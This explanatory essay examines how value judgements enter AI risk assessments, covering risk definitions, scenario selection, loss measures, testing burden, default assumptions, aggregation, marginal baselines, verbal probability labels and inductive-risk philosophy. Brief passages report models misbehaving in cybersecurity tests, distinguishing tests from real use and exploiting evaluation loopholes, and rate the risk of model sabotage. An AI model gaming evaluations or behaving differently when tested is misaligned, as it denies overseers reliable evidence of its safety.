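# Stating value judgements in risk characterisation and safety assessments of AI systems

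## What is a safety assessment of an AI system meant to tell its readers?

A safety assessment of an AI system is a written judgement of what harm the system could do, how likely that harm is, and whether the remaining danger is small enough to go ahead. Companies that build the most capable models publish such assessments of their own products. Anthropic's assessment of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, published in February 2026, concludes in its introduction that "the overall risk is very low but not negligible."

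Anthropic's rating tells readers little until they know what the company was rating. It rated "sabotage risk", its term for the risk that the model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The rating excludes threats in which people's deliberate misuse plays a central part, such as a terrorist getting the model's help with a weapon. The company's risk report of August 2026 had a wider scope. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the three threats in that report: misaligned models (models whose aims differ from those their developers intended) in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. That list still omits many other harms.

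The words "very low" also give a place on a scale. That sentence gives no number with them, so one reader may think of one chance in a thousand and another of one in a million. The scale works better for comparing one assessment with the next. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from the company's models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the label stayed the same although the risk had risen. In August the label changed to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The difference between the two labels can matter a good deal. On 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a document about two other models because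 it said "low" where the body of the text said "very low".

### What goes into a rating

Toxicologists distinguish hazard from risk. LibreTexts' *Risk Assessment*, an online textbook chapter, defines a hazard as the capability of a substance to cause an adverse effect, and risk as the probability that the effect will occur under specific conditions of exposure. Bleach is the same hazard in a locked cupboard as in an open cup, but the risk is much higher in the cup. For an AI model, the hazard is usually something the model can do. For example, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon.

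To get from that hazard to a risk, an assessor has to estimate likelihood and severity. Likelihood here is the chance that somebody tries to cause the harm, gets useful help and succeeds. Severity is how bad the result would be, for instance how many people would die. The risk also depends on safeguards, as Fable and Mythos show. They are two releases of one model, with identical weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and so the same underlying capability. Fable is open to the general public and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The residual risk, which is the risk that remains once an assessor has taken the safeguards into account, can differ between the two because it depends on who has access as well as on what the software blocks.

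Uncertainty is separate from likelihood. An assessor can be confident that a risk is moderate, or unsure whether it is tiny or large. Anthropic explained in September that it now called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low" because its uncertainty had increased after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. A reader who saw only the new label could not have known whether the company had measured more danger or had become less sure of its earlier estimate. The difference matters because greater danger calls for more safeguards, while greater uncertainty calls for better evidence.

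The word "risk" has more than one official meaning. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares two international standards. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. Under this definition, a company could count a delayed product launch as a risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the Guide 51 definition for the most capable AI systems, because the main objective there is to protect people.

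They also set out the usual order of work, which has five stages:

1. In planning, an organisation decides which system and which uses it will examine, and sets its risk acceptance criterion, the level or condition at which it will count a risk as acceptable.
2. In identification, it looks for sources of risk, the events that could follow, their consequences, and the controls already in place.
3. In analysis, it gathers evidence about likelihood and severity.
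4. In evaluation, it compares the result with the criterion and decides whether to accept the risk.
5. In mitigation, it reduces the risk until it is acceptable.

An organisation should choose the criterion before it sees the results, because otherwise it could always choose one that its system met.

In the international standards, "risk management" means this whole sequence. In an older, narrower American usage, it means only the decision about what to do, and "risk assessment" means the estimation that comes before it. The narrower usage is more helpful for discussing value judgements because it separates estimating how large a risk is from deciding whether to accept it.

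### The 1983 separation of assessment from management

The line became established through the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. The Council is the operating arm of the US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science. Congress asked for the study after bitter disputes over chemicals such as saccharin, asbestos, nitrites in food and formaldehyde in home insulation. Regulators had little evidence to work with. Scientists had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents with cancer in humans, while some 1,500 substances had reportedly caused it in animals. Laboratories had tested only about 7,000 of the more than five million known substances. Agencies had to decide anyway, so they filled the gaps with assumptions, and critics feared that the wish to regulate a chemical, or to leave it alone, would shape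 the science. Some critics wanted to move the assessments from the regulatory agencies to a separate body.

The committee of fourteen, whose members came from universities, a chemical company and a trade union, among other places, rejected that proposal. It reasoned that moving the assessors elsewhere would not supply the missing data and would make assessments less responsive to what the agencies needed to know. It asked instead for a conceptual separation, in which agencies would clearly distinguish risk assessment from risk management but the people doing them would keep talking to each other. In risk assessment, analysts use the available facts to define the health effects of exposure to a hazard. In risk management, officials choose among possible responses, taking into account engineering, economic, social and political concerns. The committee placed judgements about the acceptability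 of a risk, and about the reasonable cost of controlling it, in risk management. It also warned that if a substance's economic importance influenced the assessment, or even seemed to, people would stop believing the result.

As part of the remedy, the committee wanted agencies to write down their assessments and state why they had chosen one assumption over another. One of its members, D. Warner North, recalled in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that agencies were to make these documents public before reaching a decision and have outside scientists review them.

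The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. In hazard identification, assessors determine whether a chemical causes a given disease. Dose-response assessment relates the size of the dose to the probability of the disease, and exposure assessment estimates how many people are exposed and to how much. Risk characterisation combines these results into a description of the risk and its uncertainties that a decision-maker can use. An AI model has no dose, but a developer's assessment has similar parts: tests of what the model can do, an account of who can use those abilities and which safeguards they would have to get past, and a summary of the risk, such as "very low".

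The committee saw characterisation as a modest job. Its first chapter, the National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, says that this last step involves "no additional scientific knowledge or concepts", though the estimate might change with the assessor's judgement about how to combine groups of people who differ in sensitivity and exposure. Yet the committee's list of points for assessors to settle at this step includes which population groups should be the primary targets for protection, a question that is hard to settle by adding up results. A 1993 National Academies report asked for characterisations in terms that decision-makers and the public could understand, and in 1996 another committee, in the National Academies' *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, rejected the view that characterisation is merely a summary. Even so, the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *NRC Risk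 Assessment Paradigm* still presented the basic scheme as the model for the agency's own work in January 2021.

### Findings, policy choices and value judgements

The committee distinguishes assessment from management, but assessments still contain choices as well as facts. They contain three kinds of statement. A finding is a statement about the world that evidence can support or undermine. A policy choice is a rule or default that someone adopts when there is not enough evidence to decide. A value judgement is a judgement about what is good, bad, fair or worth its drawbacks, and evidence alone cannot settle it.

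In one of the committee's own cases, the finding is that a certain nitrosamine, a chemical compound, causes cancer in laboratory animals. Regulators also want to know what dose would give cancer to one rat in a million, but no laboratory can run an experiment large enough to observe that. The largest study on record in 1983 used 24,000 animals and was designed only to find the dose that raises the incidence of tumours by 1%. So analysts fit a mathematical curve to the results at high doses and extend it to lower ones. Three curves put the one-in-a-million dose at 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a ninetyfold spread. Analysts can rule out some curves as biologically implausible, but several often fit the data about equally well. Always using the most cautious of the plausible curves is a policy choice, and deciding whether a product is useful enough to justify one extra cancer in a million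 is a value judgement.

Scientific judgements and value judgements are harder to separate in a finished assessment. The National Academies committee noted that a scientist who decides which animals' results to rely on may regard the choice as informed scientific judgement, while a regulator sees it as a decision about how cautious to be. Philosophers still dispute how far an assessor can keep values out of the scientific part. The committee took the practical view that assessors could not remove policy from risk assessment altogether, but could identify most of the places where it entered and make their judgements and reasons explicit.

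In Anthropic's sentence about Claude Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible" could likewise combine findings about how the model behaved in tests, a default assumption about untested situations, and a view of how small a chance of catastrophe must be to count as "low". Readers cannot separate these using the wording alone, so they have to consult the documents in which developers set out their reasoning.

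### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its models. The company's leaders use it when deciding what to develop and release, and outsiders can hold the company to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework in effect since July 2026, lists dangerous capabilities and, for each one, the safeguards the company plans for itself and those it recommends for the whole industry.

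A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The developer normally writes it for whoever must accept or reject the argument, whether that is the company's own leadership, an independent reviewer or a regulator. Anthropic's framework uses the same idea but calls it a "strong argument". It recommends that developers make such an argument that, for example, their systems will not carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe.

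Developers publish a system card with a new model to report their tests, safeguards and known problems. Customers and researchers can use it to see what the model does well and where it fails. Anthropic's September 2026 card has more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, including cybersecurity and the model's own welfare. The company ran most of the tests itself, and also drew on outside testers when it judged the risks and decided whether to launch the model.

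A risk report is a developer's periodic assessment of the overall risk from its models and practices. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), for example, begins with the threat of sabotage and examines the models concerned, their capabilities and their behaviour. Under the company's framework, such a report must also contain a risk-benefit determination, which states whether the developer thinks the benefits of its activity justify the risks. The intended readers include outside reviewers and the public.

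## Where do value judgements enter an assessment?

A hypothetical company is about to release a general-purpose AI model and asks a team of its staff for a safety assessment. The team reports that the risk is "low". To reach that rating, it had to make choices that real assessors also face. Evidence helps with each choice but cannot settle any of them alone.

### The decision, the harms and the scenarios

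The team first has to know which decision it is informing. If managers ask it to compare a full release with no release, it may never examine a release to vetted customers only. *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1996 report on risk characterisation, gives an older example. In the 1970s analysts compared the risks of coal and nuclear power without considering whether the country could slow the growth of its demand for energy. That comparison would have been little help to anyone who favoured using less electricity.

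Then the team lists what could go wrong. Somebody might use the model to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. The model might give bad medical advice, help scammers or put translators out of work. The team cannot study everything, so it begins with the harms the company already has tests for.

Assessors often choose harms that can already be tested for. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six risks. It includes weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control over AI because leading developers typically test for them. The other three, a gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk, have no such standard tests. Chin also remarks that the categories in earlier overviews seem fairly subjective. The existence of a test is a practical reason to study a harm, but it does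 not make that harm more important than one nobody can yet measure.

Anyone who leaves a harm out of the total in effect counts it as zero. In 1987 two men looking for scrap metal in Brazil opened a capsule of radioactive caesium. Four people died and 50 needed medical treatment, so a count of deaths alone would make this look like a small local accident. Yet the clean-up cost $20 million, and the wholesale value of the state's farm produce fell by half. The National Academies committee used the case to argue that an assessment should cover every outcome that is reasonably important to officials and to the people affected. It accepted that nobody can analyse every conceivable harm in detail, and asked assessors to select the harms openly before the analysis begins.

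For each harm it keeps, the team needs scenarios that specify who would do what to whom. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) classified cyberattacks by attacker, target and type of attack, which gave 560 combinations. They dropped the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favoured those with a historical record. Then they looked for scenarios in which AI would make attackers more capable, let them attack more often or make new kinds of attack possible.

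Most of that pruning relies on evidence. But historical records are biased towards threats that have already happened, which is presumably why Murray and colleagues also kept a few novel scenarios. And the worse a scenario would be, the more improbable it must be before the team may ignore it. A one in 10,000 chance of losing a week of work at one firm might be negligible, while the same chance of a national power cut might be worth months of study.

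### Whose losses count

Murray and colleagues measured the harm from cyberattacks in US dollars, a natural unit for theft and ransom. But an attack that costs a bank $50 million then counts as more harmful than one that costs a rural clinic $1 million, even if patients at the clinic die, unless the assessors also put a price on those lives.

The invented team decides to count deaths instead, but it still has to choose a measure. The National Academies committee lists nine, including deaths per million people, per facility and per ton of product. The choice can reverse a conclusion. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much safer as measured by accidental deaths per million tons of coal, but slightly more dangerous by deaths per thousand employees. Someone planning the national coal supply might prefer the first measure, and a union leader the second.

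A similar reversal can happen with software. Suppose an older model had 10 million users and caused two deaths per million users, or 20 in all. A new model causes one death per million users but has 100 million users, so it causes 100 deaths. The company can truthfully report that the risk per user has halved, even though the total number of deaths has risen fivefold.

Counting every death equally is also a value judgement, although it may look neutral. Measuring lost years of life would give more weight to the deaths of young people. A simple count gives the same weight to the death of a motorcyclist who chose to ride and that of a pedestrian hit by the motorcycle, and some people would object to that. A similar distinction for AI models is between a user who ignored a warning and a bystander who never used the product.

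It is harder to decide how much weight to give harm to people who are not yet born. Economists often discount future losses, giving a loss less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a death a hundred years from now counts for less than a hundredth of a death today. The committee noted that many people find this unacceptable. But an assessor who looks only at the next year gives later deaths no weight at all.

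### How much testing is enough

The team now tests the model. A multiple-choice quiz about hacking takes an afternoon, while a realistic simulated attack on a company network takes weeks. Stopping early risks calling a dangerous model safe, but further testing may delay a harmless one.

Regulators in the European Union face this question because the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. How much testing may a regulator demand? Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, an article in the journal *Science*, answer with the EU's legal principle of proportionality. A demand has to pass three tests:

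- It must be suitable, which here means that the evaluation gives enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues ask whether it is realistic, whether it can detect meaningful changes in performance, whether it relates to the specific risk, and whether it meets the standards of measurement science.
- It must be necessary, which means that no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes money, computing power and staff time, and also intrusion into the provider's business.
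- It must be balanced, which means that the burden does not clearly outweigh the value of the information.

They apply the principle to three existing tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap, but it shows the model which pieces of code contain the flaws. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. Each can provide information that neither of the others could at a lower burden, so all three count as necessary in the legal sense.

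Science can therefore show what each extra unit of burden would achieve, but somebody still has to decide how much burden to impose. Mougan and colleagues call this a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". They see another earlier in the process, when somebody must decide from incomplete evidence whether the difference between two tests is large enough to matter. They also want regulators to weigh the burden against the provider's size and capacity. This is fair to small firms, but it could mean that two equally dangerous models receive different amounts of testing. The three-way comparison only illustrates the method. The article contains no measurements of burden and treats the weighing as an open research problem.

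They suggest testing in tiers. An evaluator begins with tests that need few resources and stops if the model clearly fails them, because a model that cannot exploit a flaw it has been shown is unlikely to do so in the real world. If the model succeeds or the result is unclear, the evaluator moves to harder tests until the risk estimate is certain enough. Stopping early is justified only if the model has shown its real ability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that the most advanced models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A team that suspects this has less reason to stop when a model fails the early tests. In any case, how certain the estimate needs to be depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

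### Defaults that fill the gaps

Some gaps remain after any amount of testing. The invented team is worried about an attack on hospital computers that would kill about 1,000 people. It expects ten groups a year to try such an attack with the model's help, and thinks a group that gets past the safeguards has a 1% chance of succeeding. In the team's tests, which lasted two weeks, one attempt in a hundred got past the safeguards, but criminals can take months.

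If the team assumes criminals will do only as well as its testers, the yearly chance of the attack is about 10 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.1%. If it assumes they will do ten times better, the chance is about 10 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1%. The two calculations use the same evidence and differ only in the default, a policy choice that depends partly on whether underestimating or overestimating the danger seems worse.

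Asking experts can narrow such a gap. Murray and colleagues have experts estimate each quantity separately, with a range around each best guess, then discuss their answers and revise them. To check an earlier step, in which they estimate the risk without AI, they sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately wrong, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, although it involved only one reviewer. When experts disagree, somebody still has to decide how to combine their answers.

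Default assumptions do the most damage when assessors don't notice them. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, British scientists assumed that radioactive caesium would soon become locked in the soil, as it does in the clay soils of southern England. But in the acidic soils of Cumbria, in the north-west, grass could still take up the caesium and pass it to sheep. Officials told farmers there that the problem would last a few weeks, but it lasted much longer. The National Academies committee also mentions estimates of farm workers' exposure to pesticides that assume the workers wear the prescribed protective gear, though many do not. An AI assessor who assumes that customers will follow the terms of use may be making the same mistake.

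### Adding up the harms

Suppose that the team adopts the more cautious default. It now has a 1% yearly chance of a hospital attack that kills 1,000 people. It also has a second scenario, an engineered disease, with a 0.001% yearly chance of killing 1,000,000. The usual summary is the expected number of deaths, which is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths:

- Hospital attack: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 expected deaths a year
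- Engineered disease: 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 expected deaths a year

By this measure the two are equally bad, but they differ greatly in likelihood. If the chances stayed the same for a century, the hospital attack would probably happen at least once, while the disease would have about a one in a thousand chance of happening.

Some writers think the rarer, larger disaster deserves more weight. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2016), Rheinberger and Treich discuss an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compared a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. The expected number of deaths is again the same. Sunstein would give priority to the first, because losing most of a country's population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. One reason to agree is that a large enough disaster can destroy the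 courts, insurers and other institutions that would help the survivors.

When researchers ask people to choose between risks with equal expected deaths, many have a preference, but it is often for the risk of a rare large loss. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from such studies. In 13 of them, people preferred that risk to smaller or more predictable losses. Three found the opposite preference and three were mixed. In one study, more than 70% of several hundred students preferred reducing accidents that kill one person to reducing accidents that kill 300, although reducing the large accidents would have saved more lives on average.

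These answers are a weak guide to what an AI assessment should do. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Small changes can also reverse the answers. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1982), Hammerton and colleagues asked 118 people whether it is better for one unidentified person in a hundred to die for certain, or for all hundred to face a separate 1% risk. The certain death was chosen by 100 of them, but when other researchers repeated the question, 42 out of 53 people chose the separate risks. Psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the same two programmes against a disease in two ways. When the results were given as lives saved, 72% of people preferred the programme with the certain result, but when they were given as deaths, 78% preferred the gamble.

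People's fear may also level off as the number of possible deaths rises. *The Risks We Dread* reports four experiments in which people feared a threat to their town more if it would kill 100 residents rather than 10, but not significantly more if it would kill 1,000 rather than 100. This may help explain why people underweight large disasters, but it hardly justifies doing so.

An assessor can build either attitude into a formula. Rheinberger and Treich describe one that raises the number of deaths to some power before multiplying by the probability. A power of 1 gives ordinary expected deaths. With a power of 1.2, the hospital attack scores about 40 and the disease about 158, so the disease is four times as bad. With a power of 0.84, which Rheinberger estimated from people's choices about road accidents, the hospital attack scores 3.3 and the disease 1.1, so the attack is three times as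 bad. Measuring the model's abilities could not show which power is right.

### Compared with what?

So far the team has treated its model as if no other existed. Now suppose models from all companies together create a 1.0% chance of a catastrophe each year, and withdrawing this company's models would cut that chance to 0.9%. The company's marginal risk is the difference, 0.1 percentage points, while the absolute risk is 1.0%.

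The marginal figure is useful to someone who controls only this company's models, because it shows how much risk withdrawing them would remove, which can then be weighed against the lost benefits. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, adds that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. The absolute figure describes the danger people live with. A government needs it to decide whether that danger is tolerable. Companies considering shared limits need it too, because together they could remove far more than 0.1 points.

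Reporting only marginal risk can make a large danger seem to be nobody's responsibility. Suppose that ten companies sell models that are equally useful to criminals. If one company withdraws its model, the criminals switch to another and the risk stays at 1.0%. Each company can then truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although their models together create the whole danger. A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, objects that this approach works against cooperation. It adds that, with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total, which is unlikely to make an unacceptable chance of human extinction acceptable. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the total divides evenly among the companies. When criminals can switch freely, the marginal figure can be much lower and give even more false reassurance.

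Residents of Chester, Pennsylvania, raised a similar objection in the 1990s. Their city of about 40,000 people already had two oil refineries, a rubbish incinerator and several heavily contaminated sites when a company proposed a plant to clean polluted soil. The state planned to estimate how much the new plant alone would add to health risks. Community representatives replied that a city with more than its share of pollution should not have to take another hazardous plant, and the regional office of the federal Environmental Protection Agency agreed to study the city's pollution as a whole. Only this wider study could show whether residents were already bearing too much pollution.

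An assessor who settles on marginal risk must still choose a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI, for instance one with the technology of 2023, with a world that already has the riskiest models on the market. Suppose that five releases in a row each add 0.1 points of risk. If each is compared with the latest models, every report will show an increase of 0.1, even though the total increase since before the first release is 0.5. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total rises unnoticed because everyone keeps moving the baseline. A fixed baseline avoids this, but over the years it becomes less useful for showing a company what its own next release would change.

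### The word at the top

Finally, the team has to put its result into words. The best evidence on how readers understand such words comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a fixed scale in which "unlikely" means a probability below 33% and "very unlikely" one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability each was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences, another could also open the IPCC's table of meanings, and two more saw a range of numbers beside each probability term.

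When the text gave no numbers, the median reader took both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean 33%. With numbers, the medians fell to 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely". Both were closer to the intended meanings, though the median for "very unlikely" was still too high. The share of answers outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%. Half the sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative, which might have confused people, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

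Later work supports the main result. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of 924 people on sentences from US intelligence reports. On average, the range a reader gave overlapped with the official range by 32% with words alone and by 66% with the numbers in brackets beside them. A link to a table of definitions, or a pop-up box, helped much less, so a company that defines "low" only in an appendix should not expect readers to use the definition.

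None of these experiments tested the labels used in AI reports, which are probably harder to interpret. "Very unlikely" describes only a probability, whereas "low risk" combines probability with severity and also suggests that the danger is tolerable. Using numbers would remove much of the ambiguity about probability and severity, but it would not settle whether a given chance of catastrophe should be called low.

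Safety assessments of a new particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States mixed value judgements with physics. Physicists were assessing the risk that the collider would create a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. One group calculated that the chance was below 2 in 100 million and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that, with six billion people alive, this bound still allowed up to 120 expected deaths. Another group said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised that wording, they removed it and wrote that they were not trying to decide what limit was acceptable. Both figures were upper limits, not estimates, and the second group thought that theory alone ruled out a disaster. The group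 could remove its reassuring wording and keep its physics unchanged because the wording had never followed from the physics.

The table lists the choices in the invented assessment and what each can do to the result.

| Choice | Some alternatives | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Options compared | Full release or none; also release to vetted customers | A safer option may never come up |
| Harms | Catastrophes only; also fraud, bad advice and lost jobs | Any harm left out counts as zero |
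| Threat scenarios | Only threats with a historical record; also new ones | Leaving out the engineered disease halves the expected deaths, from 20 to 10 |
| Whose losses, in what measure | Deaths per million users; all deaths | Risk per user halves while total deaths rise fivefold |
| Amount of testing | Stop after a cheap test; continue to realistic ones | Less delay but more uncertainty, or the reverse |
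| Defaults | Criminals do as well as testers; ten times better | The chance of the hospital attack is 0.1% or 1% |
| Adding up | Power of 1; 1.2; 0.84 | The scenarios are equal; the disease is four times as bad; the attack is three times as bad |
| Baseline | Subtract the risk from other companies' models; do not subtract it | The reported risk is 0.1 points or 1.0% |
| Label | A word alone; a word with a range beside it | Readers' estimates come closer to the intended meaning with the range |

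## Can assessors keep their own values out?

The hypothetical team could have left many of its value judgements to the company's managers. The managers would choose which harms to study and whose losses to count, the team would find out the facts, and the managers would then decide whether the risk was acceptable. This arrangement relies on what philosophers call the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in deciding whether the evidence supports a scientific claim. Scientists can still prefer simple or consistent theories under this ideal, because those preferences may help them find the truth.

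The best-known challenge to keeping values out of assessments is the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. The philosopher Carl Hempel first used the term in 1965, but others had already made the argument.

### Rudner's argument

Later writers usually start from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* ("qua" means "as"). Rudner thought the usual objections to value-free science were weak. Scientists choose which problems to study, but that choice comes before the research. They have prejudices too, but a good scientist tries to keep them out of the results. Rudner wanted to show that even a perfect scientist would have to make value judgements, and reasoned as follows:

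1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
5. So making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

A company should demand very strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but it can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a faulty buckle does little harm. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously considered the question.

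Scientists make the same choice when they set the significance level of a statistical test. At a level of 5%, the test will wrongly show an effect in about one in 20 cases where there is none. A level of 1% gives fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Scientists cannot choose between these levels on the basis of the data alone.

### How sure is sure enough?

An assessor can calculate how strong the evidence should be by putting a cost on each mistake. Let B be the cost of withholding an AI system that is in fact safe, mainly the benefits that people lose. Let L be the cost of releasing one that is in fact dangerous. If the probability of danger is p, there are four possible outcomes:

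| | Dangerous (probability p) | Safe (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Lose L | Lose nothing |
| Withhold | Lose nothing | Lose B |

The expected loss is p × L from releasing the system and (1 − p) × B from withholding it. Withholding is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × B, or equivalently when p is greater than B/(B + L).

If B is 1 and L is 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. If L is 999, it is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. If a system has a 0.5% probability of danger and L is 99, releasing it has an expected loss of about 0.5 and withholding it a loss of about 1, so the company should release it. If L is 999, the evidence is the same but the expected loss from releasing the system rises to about 5, so the company should withhold it.

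The formula depends only on how many times worse one mistake is than the other, so nobody needs to put an exact value on either. It does assume that both correct decisions have a value of zero. *Inductive risk* (Dressel 2022) gives a more general version with a separate value for each of the four outcomes, which reduces to the simple formula under that assumption.

### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements. He concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, but say how probable each one is and leave other people to act on that probability.

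His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor has to decide whether to inject a child with it, and a vet whether to inject a pet monkey. The probability of contamination is the same for both, but infecting a child would be worse than infecting a monkey, so the vet might reasonably use a batch that the doctor should refuse. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, that may be wrong for one of them. Applying the doctor's strict standard to everyone would not help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys.

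The assessor of the AI system can likewise report a 0.5% probability of danger. A reader who puts L at 99 will want to release the system, and a reader who puts it at 999 will not. This is a good answer to much of Rudner's argument, because the assessor can report the probability without deciding whether the system is safe enough.

Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists could just report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.5% must accept the hypothesis that it is 0.5%, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgements. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. That seems right, since people can be fairly confident of rain without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. But Jeffrey called Rudner's objection one of the weightiest against his view. He admitted other objections too, including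 that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probabilities attached.

Assessors also face a practical difficulty, because whoever commissions an assessment may want the answer in a particular form. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise governments have to make value judgements for pragmatic reasons like this. For example, an assessor who must tick "low", "medium" or "high" cannot write 0.5%. If the evidence falls near a boundary, the assessor has to consider whether overstating or understating the risk would be worse.

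### What lies behind the 0.5%

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) gives a stronger reply to Jeffrey. Before scientists can report a probability, they have to accept a method, a set of data and an interpretation of it, and they can be wrong about each. Douglas's examples are studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without any dioxin, so researchers have to decide how large a difference between the dosed and undosed groups counts as a real effect. A stricter standard makes them less likely to blame the chemical for a chance result but more likely to miss a cancer risk. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors at once.

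The same thing can happen with the AI system. Suppose the 0.5% came from 400 simulations, each representing a year of use. One ended in a clear accident, and in four others the system did something reckless that a human operator might have stopped in time. The yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 400 (0.25%) if only the clear accident counts, or 5 in 400 (1.25%) if all five count. The assessor thinks there is a 75% chance that the lower figure is right, so the overall probability is 0.75 × 0.25% + 0.25 × 1.25% = 0.5%.

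Another assessor might count every doubtful case as an accident and would then report 1.25% from the same simulations, so the system would fail even the lenient 1% threshold. Jeffrey's division of labour fails here because the assessor chooses how cautiously to count before the reader chooses L, and a reader who sees only the final number cannot correct for the assessor's choice.

This does not prove that the first assessor's 75% came from a value judgement, since it might rest on good records of how quickly operators step in. But if the records are poor, the assessor still has to choose a figure. Douglas holds that scientists in this position should think about who would be hurt if they were wrong, because they have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else and other people rely on their word.

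Douglas allows scientists to use values in deciding how much evidence to demand, but not as evidence. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, illustrates the difference with cancer. Having cancer is bad, but if I have it, it is good for me to believe that I do. The value of a correct belief can affect how carefully I check, but my wish to be healthy is not evidence that I am.

### Reporting the uncertainty instead

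Defenders of the value-free ideal can reply that the assessor should deal with the doubtful simulations by reporting both counts. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists can systematically avoid value-laden decisions by making their uncertainties explicit and wording their findings carefully. The assessor could write that the yearly chance of an accident is between 0.25% and 1.25%, depending on whether operators would have stepped in.

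Reporting both counts works well for a reader with a threshold of 0.1%, who should withhold the system on either count, whatever the assessor thinks of the doubtful cases. For a reader with a threshold of 1%, the two counts fall on opposite sides of the threshold. That reader has to examine the four doubtful cases or choose how cautious to be, which at least leaves the choice to the person making the decision.

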